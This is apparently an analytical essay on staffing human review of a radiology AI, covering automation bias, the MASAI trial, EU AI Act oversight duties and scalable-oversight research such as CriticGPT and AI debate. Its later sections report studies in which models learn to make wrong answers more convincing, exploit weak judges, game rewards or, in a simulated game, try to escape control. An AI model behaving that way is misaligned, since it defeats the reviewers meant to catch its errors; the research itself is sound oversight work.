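A junior doctor doesn't have to settle a disagreement with the AI alone. The radiology department can pass the scan to a senior, but it has few seniors and must decide which scans they see. It could choose between four designs:

- A senior reviews every AI reading.
- A junior reviews every AI reading and escalates the doubtful ones to a senior.
- The AI and a junior read each scan separately, and a senior settles their disagreements.
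- The AI decides the scans it reads reliably, and doctors read the rest.

### The same 1,000 scans under different designs

Suppose each scan has only two answers, fracture or no fracture. As before, the AI is right on 85% of scans, a junior on 75% and a senior on 92%. Each reading takes three minutes, so 1,000 readings take 50 hours. Three minutes is close to the average of 2.8 minutes per patient that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recorded for chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

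| Design | Scans a senior sees | AI errors no senior sees | Final accuracy | Senior hours | Junior hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 150 | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Senior reviews everything | 1,000 | 0 | 93% | 50 | 0 |
| Junior sees the AI's answer and escalates doubts | 130 | 105 | 88.5% | 6.5 | 50 |
| AI and junior read separately, unrelated errors | 325 | 37.5 | 93.7% | 16 | 50 |
| AI and junior read separately, 90 shared errors | 220 | 90 | 89.2% | 11 | 50 |
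| AI and junior read separately, senior right on 80% of disputes | 325 | 37.5 | 89.8% | 16 | 50 |

Having the AI and the junior read scans separately works surprisingly well if their errors are unrelated. If the AI is right on 85% of scans and the junior on 75%, both are right on 637.5 in 1,000. Only the AI is right on 212.5, and only the junior on 112.5, so they disagree on 325. On the other 37.5, both give the same wrong answer and nobody notices. The senior reviews the 325 disputed scans and gets 92% of them right, or 299, which brings the total read correctly to 936.5.

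That is better than the senior reviewer's own 92%, because the procedure amounts to a majority vote among three readers. The senior reviewer votes only when the first two disagree, which saves about two-thirds of their time.

Separate readings don't necessarily save money, since the juniors now spend 50 hours on blind reads. They cost less overall than having a senior review everything only if an hour of senior time costs more than about 1.5 times an hour of junior time. A department that can hire plenty of juniors but no more seniors might choose separate readings anyway.

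### When a senior reviews everything

The senior in the running example corrects 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct readings, for a final accuracy of 93%. Without the AI, the senior would read the same scans in the same 50 hours with 92% accuracy, so this design doesn't help a department that wants to save senior time.

It typically fails because the senior stops looking carefully. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, explains this as a problem of incentives in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. When the AI is nearly always right, a careful check rarely finds anything, so an employer has to pay more and more to make careful checking worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when errors are rare.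 The 93% figure therefore holds only if the senior is as attentive on the thousandth scan as on the first.

The other problem is volume. If AI doubles a team's output, a senior sign-off rule like the one Amazon denies introducing could easily create a queue that seniors clear by approving work without reading it.

Full senior review makes most sense when there are few cases and a mistake would be very damaging or hard to undo. It also makes sense in the first weeks with a new AI, when nobody knows yet which cases it gets wrong.

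### When a junior escalates doubts

When the AI reads 850 of 1,000 scans correctly, a junior who sees its answer first objects to 85 of the correct readings (10%) and 45 of the 150 wrong ones (30%). The senior reviews those 130 scans and gets about 120 right. The other 105 errors go through. Together with the 765 correct readings the junior accepted, that makes about 885 correct scans, or 88.5%.

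This is the same junior whose overrides fail the break-even condition and lower accuracy to 81%. The junior's objections are wrong just as often, but a senior now checks them before they change anything. A department that lets juniors overrule the AI could gain 7.5 points of accuracy by asking them to escalate instead, which would take six and a half senior hours per 1,000 scans.

The typical failure is automation bias. A junior reading blind would disagree with 75% of the AI's errors, but one who has seen its answer objects to only 30%. Juniors who see the answer also escalate fewer scans that the AI got right, so in both designs the AI is wrong on about 35% of the scans that reach the senior, and each senior hour adds about five correct readings. The difference is that the blind read sends the senior more scans. With ten more senior hours, the department would get about 52 more readings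 right.

Escalating doubts is therefore a reasonable design when senior reviewers have hardly any time. It also suits tasks where a mistake is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, because *r* would then be much higher than 30%. But it is unlikely to save the department much junior time, at least in radiology, where Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions made radiologists about 4% slower.

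### What separate readings depend on

In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who gave their opinion first still changed a third of their correct opinions to match wrong advice, which suggests that asking juniors to answer first isn't enough. For separate readings to work, the department's software has to lock the junior's answer and send any disagreement straight to a senior. If juniors can revise their answers after seeing the AI's, many disagreements will disappear before a senior sees them.

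The calculation also assumes that the AI and the junior make unrelated errors, which is unlikely. A faint fracture, for example, is hard for both to see. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists reading without AI gave higher probabilities of disease on images where the AI's prediction was higher, even among patients with the same reference diagnosis. The AI and the radiologists were evidently responding to some of the same features.

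Suppose the AI and the junior share 90 errors instead of 37.5. The AI is then wrong alone on 60 scans and the junior alone on 160, so only 220 scans reach the senior. The number of correct final readings is 690 + 0.92 × 220 ≈ 892, or 89.2%. Each extra shared error reduces that number by 0.84.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of people with GPT-5-mini gives some idea of how much overlap to expect between human and AI errors. Both were wrong on 22.2% of the questions, compared with the 17.6% expected if their errors were unrelated. If errors in the radiology department were equally correlated, there would be about 69 shared errors and the final accuracy would be 91%. But the study used questions about facts and long documents, which are a poor guide to X-rays, so the department should measure the overlap itself.

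This is easier than it sounds. When there are only two possible answers, the number of disagreements per 1,000 scans is

150 + 250 − 2 × shared errors

where 150 and 250 are the errors that the AI and the junior make separately. If the department has measured both error rates and sees only 220 disagreements, there must be 90 shared errors. It doesn't need to know which scans they are. With more than two possible answers, the AI and the junior can be wrong in different ways, and a senior will see some of the scans that both got wrong.

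An AI that makes different mistakes from the junior can be more useful than one that makes fewer mistakes. If the AI were right on only 80% of scans but its errors were unrelated to the junior's, separate readings would give 92.2%, three points better than with the 85% AI that shares 90 errors with the junior. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, says in Wharton Human AI Research's article that a slightly weaker model can make a better partner if it uses different information from the person. The AI that scores highest on its own may therefore not be the best one for a hospital to buy.

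The senior's accuracy on disputed scans is also uncertain. The 92% figure is for all scans, and disputed ones are probably harder. If the senior is right on only 80% of them, final accuracy falls to 637.5 + 0.80 × 325 = 897.5, or 89.8%. If there are also 90 shared errors, it falls to 86.6%, which is barely better than using the AI alone. Disputes may also take longer than three minutes each. At six minutes each, 325 disputes would take 32.5 senior hours, still well below the 50 hours needed to review every scan.

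When the AI's errors are unrelated to the junior's, the AI is right in 65% of their disputes. Sending those disputes to a senior is therefore better than always siding with the AI if the senior is right on more than 65% of them. If the AI and the junior share 90 errors, the senior needs to be right on more than 73%. A department should test its seniors on disputed scans with known answers before adopting this design. Separate readings are best for tasks with many similar cases and short, comparable answers. They are poorly suited to long reports or code, where two people can write quite different versions that are both fine.

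### When the AI decides some cases alone

The department could also save junior time by letting the AI decide the scans on which it is reliable. Suppose it is confident about 600 of the 1,000 scans and gets 97% of those right. It gets only 67% of the other 400 right, and these go to a senior. They are harder for people too, so the senior gets only 85% of them right, compared with about 97% of the easier scans. Together, the AI and the senior get 582 + 340 = 922 scans right, or 92.2%.

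This is as accurate as having a senior reviewer read every scan, and it takes 20 senior hours and no junior hours. The department must accept that nobody will look at the 18 scans on which the AI was confident and wrong.

The result depends on whether the AI's confidence identifies the scans it gets right, so the handover scores in Radiology's Last Exam are useful here. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the AI would get only 85% of the 600 scans right. The senior would get 92% of an ordinary mix of 400 scans right, so final accuracy would fall to 87.8%. A model that is well calibrated on one hospital's patients may be badly calibrated on another's, and nobody would notice quickly because no doctor reads the confident cases. To catch this, the department could have seniors read a small random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answer.

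If a junior takes the remaining 400 hard scans and gets only 60% of them right, the junior does worse on them than the AI would. The department would then get 82.2% of all scans right, less than if it had used the AI for everything. This design therefore suits high volumes of routine work where the AI's confidence has proved reliable in local tests and seniors can take the remaining scans.

### Should doctors see the AI's prediction on the hard cases?

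Agarwal and colleagues found that showing doctors the AI's prediction on difficult scans often doesn't help, even though it gives them more information. Their chest X-ray experiment tested whether the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history helped 227 radiologists. Yu and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment to find out which radiologists benefit from AI.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But showing radiologists the predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

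The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did better with AI when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes that explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading when both came largely from the same image. The model that best fits their answers is approximately

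log-odds with AI = 0.87 × log-odds alone + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

where log-odds means the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have weights of 1 and 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of disease. The AI also predicts 30%, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who gave the prediction full weight as fresh evidence would go up to 62%. With the weights above, the radiologist ends up at about 40%, so giving the AI too little weight partly makes up for counting the shadow twice.

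Radiologists sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction because they ignored the overlap. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. If they had only underweighted the AI, they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the AI could never have made their decisions worse on average.

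Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing, and they varied the dollar cost assigned to a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division of work with the fewest costly errors also saved about $5 per case compared with having radiologists decide every case.

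The argument for assigning each case to either a human or the AI depends on the mistakes radiologists made, so it would weaken if they learned to avoid them. If they combined the evidence perfectly and a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and radiologists should use it on all the rest. The participants had seen only 50 practice examples, so they had little chance to learn. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by the second year, which suggests that at least the underweighting can fade. It is less clear whether people also learn to allow for the overlap, because it is much harder to notice.

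The researchers calculated this division of work from their data but didn't test it. Radiologists who know they receive only the scans with uncertain AI predictions might read them differently. The calculation also covered one disease at a time, while an X-ray can show several. And the AI was an older model that gave only probabilities, so the results may not apply to one that provides explanations or suggests a diagnosis the doctor hadn't considered.

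### Selective advice and people who think they are experts

An AI can also withhold advice on some cases, which may change how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, published in October 2026, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

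The AI gave one group advice on every decision and withheld it from the other group on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the experiment. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
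| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The drop among people with lower self-ratings was not statistically significant, but the two groups' reactions did differ significantly. The accuracy of people's first answers made no detectable difference. A junior doctor who feels like an expert might therefore react as the self-described experts did.

Withholding advice seems to have stopped these people from losing interest in it. When their first answer was wrong, self-described experts in both groups at first switched about equally often (57% and 61%). Once the AI began withholding advice from one group, those who still always got advice switched 41% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got less, who also found the decisions less mentally tiring. But the reduced tiredness explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so the reason for most of the effect is unknown.

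The AI's advice in the experiment was always correct, so accepting more of it could not reduce accuracy. In a hospital, the same effect might also make seniors accept more of the AI's mistakes. The lower *u* would then raise accuracy, but the lower *r* would reduce it. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would withhold it on the cases that are hardest for it. Still, the experiment is a reason to judge selective advice separately for seniors and juniors rather than by its average effect on all staff. If it makes seniors more receptive and juniors slightly less so, the department could use it only for seniors and send them the scans on which the AI abstains.

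### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, is the best evidence that an AI can safely help decide how much human attention a case gets. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, the AI decided which ones needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each examination in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false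 alarm.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. On examinations that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. This resembles a blind read, except that the radiologist knew the score and could change their mind after seeing the marks. Radiologists could also refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

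| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with practically no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have harmed the woman. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were high-grade, which are more likely to become dangerous.

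A screening programme also has to check whether it is missing cancers that show up later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer or more had unnecessary treatment.

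MASAI and the X-ray experiment tested different ways of combining radiologists with AI, so the fact that radiologists with AI clearly did well in MASAI doesn't necessarily contradict the X-ray experiment's advice to use either a human or an AI. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities while forming their opinion, whereas those in MASAI saw the AI's marks only after reading the images. MASAI also used the AI to direct extra human attention to the riskiest examinations. The trial tested these measures together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the second readers, the marks or the instruction to call back the riskiest 1%.

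MASAI also provides little evidence about junior readers. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in reading screening mammograms, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. A department that gave the single readings to trainees would be running a riskier system than the one MASAI tested. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the AI didn't decide any case alone.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to having a person and an AI read separately. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI detected about as many cancers as the usual two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The trial also tried AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists didn't know the AI's result, and any examination above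 a set risk score went to a consensus conference. The conference had the senior's role in the department's separate-readings design, but the AI could send it a case that neither radiologist had flagged.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

A hospital in the European Union will also have to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. These rules put duties on both the company that provides the AI and the organisation that uses it.

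Under Article 14, as published by the European Commission, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor how it works
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

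Article 26 covers the hospital's own duties. Under its full wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, overseers need "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority, and organisations can arrange their own resources. A junior doctor who is allowed to override the AI but can't reach a senior when in doubt arguably lacks that support.

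The two articles don't require any particular one of the four designs. Oversight has to be effective and proportionate to the risk, but Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve every output. It has a stricter rule only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule doesn't require the two people to judge without seeing the AI's answer. If both know that the AI has labelled a face as a match, they could easily make the same mistake.

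The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A hospital could therefore train every junior on automation bias and still have juniors who approve most of the AI's errors. Measured values of *u* and *r* would be much better evidence of competence than a training certificate.

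The EU has postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines, which companies need in order to comply. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An AI that reads scans would normally fall under the later date.

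## Helping weaker reviewers judge a stronger system

All four staffing designs need seniors to settle the hard cases. Instead of hiring more seniors, the radiology department could give its juniors ways to judge readings that they couldn't have produced themselves. With an AI that is 85% accurate, each percentage point added to a junior's false override rate *u* cancels the gain from adding 5.7 points to their correction rate *r*. An aid that helps juniors spot more errors can therefore still lower overall accuracy if it also leads them to override more correct readings.

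### Sandwiching, from proposal to experiment

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes a sandwiching experiment, in which the AI is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers first pick a task with no simple automatic score, such as giving advice. They train the model with demonstrations and feedback from the stronger group to see how well it can do. Then they look for a process that lets the weaker group get the same performance from it. In one of Cotra's examples, people who know only one language try, with a dictionary, to match the results of people fluent in both English and French.

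Cotra expected the weaker group to need several kinds of help. AI models could explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and the model under test could justify its answers in simpler language. Researchers could also split a problem among many people or train them better. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra agreed that the experts should contribute nothing to the weaker group's training process. Otherwise the method might fail once no human expert is better than the AI.

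A reader objected that businesses have faced this problem for centuries. When a business owner who knows no contract law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. This suggests that a knowledgeable adviser only partly makes up for what the reviewer doesn't know.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment in 2022. They left the model unchanged and used existing answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. Another five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 alone.

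Two people working alone, one in each group, scored 84% and 89%, far above the others and above the model. Bowman and colleagues left them out because the experiment required people who were weaker than the model. The table shows the results for the other eight.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
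| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who were less accurate than the model at its best beat it by about ten points when they worked with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found such synergy to be unusual when the AI is the stronger partner. A likely reason is that participants could cross-examine the assistant, clear the conversation and ask again, rather than just approve a finished answer. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and when they asked about a story, they often requested a quotation they could look up.

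Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge removes a major difficulty of real oversight. This feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The assistant also made people overconfident, which is a bigger concern for a hospital because a junior doctor who feels sure of an answer would see no reason to call a senior. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

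These results are now mostly of historical interest. The best models of 2026 would probably match the experts on the exam questions, so the experiment would lack the stronger human group that sandwiching requires. Researchers have since moved from open-ended chat to more specific aids.

### Critiques that name a flaw

An AI critic lists the faults in another AI's answer, so that a weaker reviewer only has to confirm each one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code.

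In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted this check and warned that someone could get around it with a similarly named folder. An engineer who hadn't noticed the flaw could confirm it in a minute by trying to open a file in "/safedir2".

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would rate highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

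The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors who didn't know who had written which critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform CriticGPT.

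CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's but with fewer invented bugs. The people contributed mainly by removing invented bugs, which is a useful job for a junior. The experiment rated critiques rather than decisions to accept or reject code, so it doesn't provide values of *u* and *r*.

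CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not about code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. There was also no independent answer key, so persuasive critiques could have led some raters to mark down good answers.

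### Debate before a weaker judge

A single critic can invent a flaw without anyone contradicting it. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

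*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on debate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges here, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This last result matters most for a junior doctor, who looks at the same scan as the AI.

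Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate would therefore help junior reviewers but be of little use to senior ones.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed roughly the same with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

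The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below 50% accuracy and didn't end far above it. The published percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it requires more juniors per case.

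GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the statements without a debate and 90% with one. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to copy GPT-5.2 than to judge the debate. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct people's misconceptions, but not that a person who judges a debate improves on a strong AI's answer.

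The gain was smaller in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. With debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, but AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Judges may also respond to style more than substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, flawed logic or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge,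 so the average trick might have a smaller effect.

The order of speaking mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A hospital could show each debate to two juniors in opposite orders, but they would often disagree and need a senior to decide.

Most debate experiments also differ from a sign-off in that the judge sees two answers on equal terms, whereas a junior doctor sees one answer and knows that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of judges in the doctor's position and concludes that helping them meaningfully is hard. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also has the judge assess one proposed answer, with arguments from a critic, and reports a benefit for weaker judges.

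### Splitting the work into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. In Bowman's experiment, participants split a four-choice exam question into four true-or-false questions and cleared the conversation after each. If the assistant called two of the choices true, they knew at least one of those answers was wrong. They also asked for individual facts and definitions before asking the whole question, so that a wrong overall answer wouldn't influence them.

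In a more ambitious version, a person splits a problem among several others, who can split their parts again until each piece is small enough to handle quickly. Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions helped with facts and long texts but not with deception, which suggests one limit of this approach. A reviewer can accept every piece and still miss a problem with how the pieces fit together.

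Checking many parts also creates many chances to object to something correct. Suppose an AI's report has ten steps, and a single wrong step makes the conclusion wrong. A junior corrects a wrong step 70% of the time and changes a correct one only 2% of the time. For a report with no errors, the chance that the junior changes at least one step is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The junior's ratio *r*/*u* is then 0.70/0.18, or about 3.8, which is too low for the review to improve on an AI that is 85% accurate. If the junior changed only 1% of correct steps, the ratio would be 7.3 and the review would help. The junior could instead send the doubtful step to a senior, who would need to check only that step.

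### When the AI learns what reviewers approve

Companies often train AI models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters are juniors, the training discourages the mistakes they notice and can reward the ones they miss. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

Even without that effect, such training can make a junior's review less useful. In the radiology department, the AI makes 150 errors per 1,000 scans and the junior corrects 45 of them. Suppose training on the junior's verdicts removes exactly those 45 errors and changes nothing else. The AI is then 89.5% accurate, but the junior can't correct any of the remaining 105 errors. If the junior still changes 10% of the correct readings, the final accuracy is about 81%, the same as before the training.

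Debate may reduce this problem, but the problem can still occur. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues, who found that training debaters before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate training led to less reward gaming than ordinary training on AI feedback.

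### When people keep trusting a bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people eventually notice that an adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and in the early experiments got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some experiments also included an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

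When people never learned the correct answers and felt unsure about the fifth question, the adviser that had always been wrong changed their minds 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the adviser that had always been right.

The third experiment was a harder test for the AI adviser. As the fifth question, each of the 420 students got the one they had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

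| | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but the good one could then persuade two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. They had learned from the feedback how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. For a junior reviewer working with an AI that is usually right, such feedback could lower both *u* and *r*.

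People also started with high trust in their advisers. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers succeeded in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%, and the gap was already there in the first conversation. People who had used a consistently wrong adviser couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. The volunteer in the deception chess game likewise trusted one of the liars.

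People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate on their own, but no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting. Confidence also made people harder to persuade, much more so when their answer was right than when it was wrong. Across the experiments, the AI was about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones when people were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive for true ones when they were 90% confident. A senior reviewer who really knows the answer is therefore somewhat better protected than a hesitant junior.

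The participants were mostly students, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers. Few AI systems in hospitals are instructed to argue for a wrong diagnosis. Doctors would probably resist such arguments more than these students did, but they would also rarely learn the correct answer within minutes of each decision.

### How far behind a reviewer can be

An aid that works for a junior slightly behind the AI may fail for one far behind it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how AI models of different abilities performed when they oversaw one another in four games. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a given gap in general ability, even with models of intermediate ability to bridge it. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would leave the weaker player with about 9% of the points,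 the estimates were:

- 51.7% in debate
- 13.5% in Mafia, a game about finding a hidden enemy
- 10.0% when the overseer had to spot a deliberate flaw in code
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its company's control.

The success rates fell further with stronger systems. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The overseers were all AI models, and the models they oversaw worked against them, so the percentages don't apply to a junior doctor checking an honest AI. The decline is still a reason to retest an aid whenever the department installs a much stronger AI.

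### Which aids suit a junior

An aid is most likely to raise *r* without raising *u* if it gives the junior something they can verify. An engineer can run the input that supposedly breaks a program, and if the critic invented the bug, the program will work. A team could let juniors reject AI-written code only for faults they have reproduced, and have them escalate the rest. CriticGPT's quotations and the story passages that Bowman's participants looked up serve a similar purpose. The detective experiment fits this idea too. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may simply have been better judges.

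Radiology has fewer faults of this kind. Heatmaps helped in Pesapane's mammography experiment, but a junior reviewer who looks at the right shadow may still not know whether it is a fracture.

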